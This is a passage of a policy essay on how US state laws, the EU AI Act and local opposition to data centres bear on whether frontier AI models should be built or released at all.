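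The state laws mainly govern how companies develop AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will require similar frameworks and reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. None of these laws limits how capable a model a company may train.

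The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, such as software that infers employees' emotions at work, so European legislators have considered whether certain kinds of AI should exist. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now also restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market. That power could keep a dangerous model away from European customers, but it would not prevent an American or Chinese company from training the model and selling it elsewhere.

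The state laws do not ban the release of dangerous models, but California's record suggests that the state considered this option openly before rejecting it. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom argued that the bill singled out models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His argument is disputable, but the ban reached his desk and he gave reasons for rejecting it. SB 53, which passed the next year, left the ban out.

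States also have a practical reason to avoid the question of whether to build AI. If California forbade a training run, the company could move it to Texas. Legislators who hold back for this reason are relying on the conditional claim, which is largely correct for a single state. It is a weaker excuse for Congress, which can bind every American developer and has not passed a comparable law.

Governments sometimes decide product by product whether a company may sell something. Drug regulators can keep a new medicine off the market, whereas car safety laws mostly regulate how manufacturers build cars. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, nearly three quarters of respondents wanted AI to be regulated like medicines. Amodei's November proposal to let the US government block risky training runs would go further, because it would apply before a model existed. Now that the head of a leading developer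 has proposed this power, legislators who leave it out of a bill will find it harder to say that nobody raised the idea.

People have been much more willing to question whether AI companies should build data centres than whether they should build other things. YouGov found that 60% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their community. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. A news report reposted on an online forum as *AI Crisis of Trust* says New York's governor ordered a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres, but a forum repost is weak evidence for such a striking decision.

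These campaigns make it doubtful that talk of inevitability has left the public generally resigned. Residents who oppose a data centre can usually attend a planning meeting and vote out the officials responsible. People who object to the training of a more capable model have no equivalent meeting, and that may discourage them more than chief executives' claims that advanced AI is inevitable. A company that loses a local vote can also build in another town, so local opposition may only change where data centres are built.
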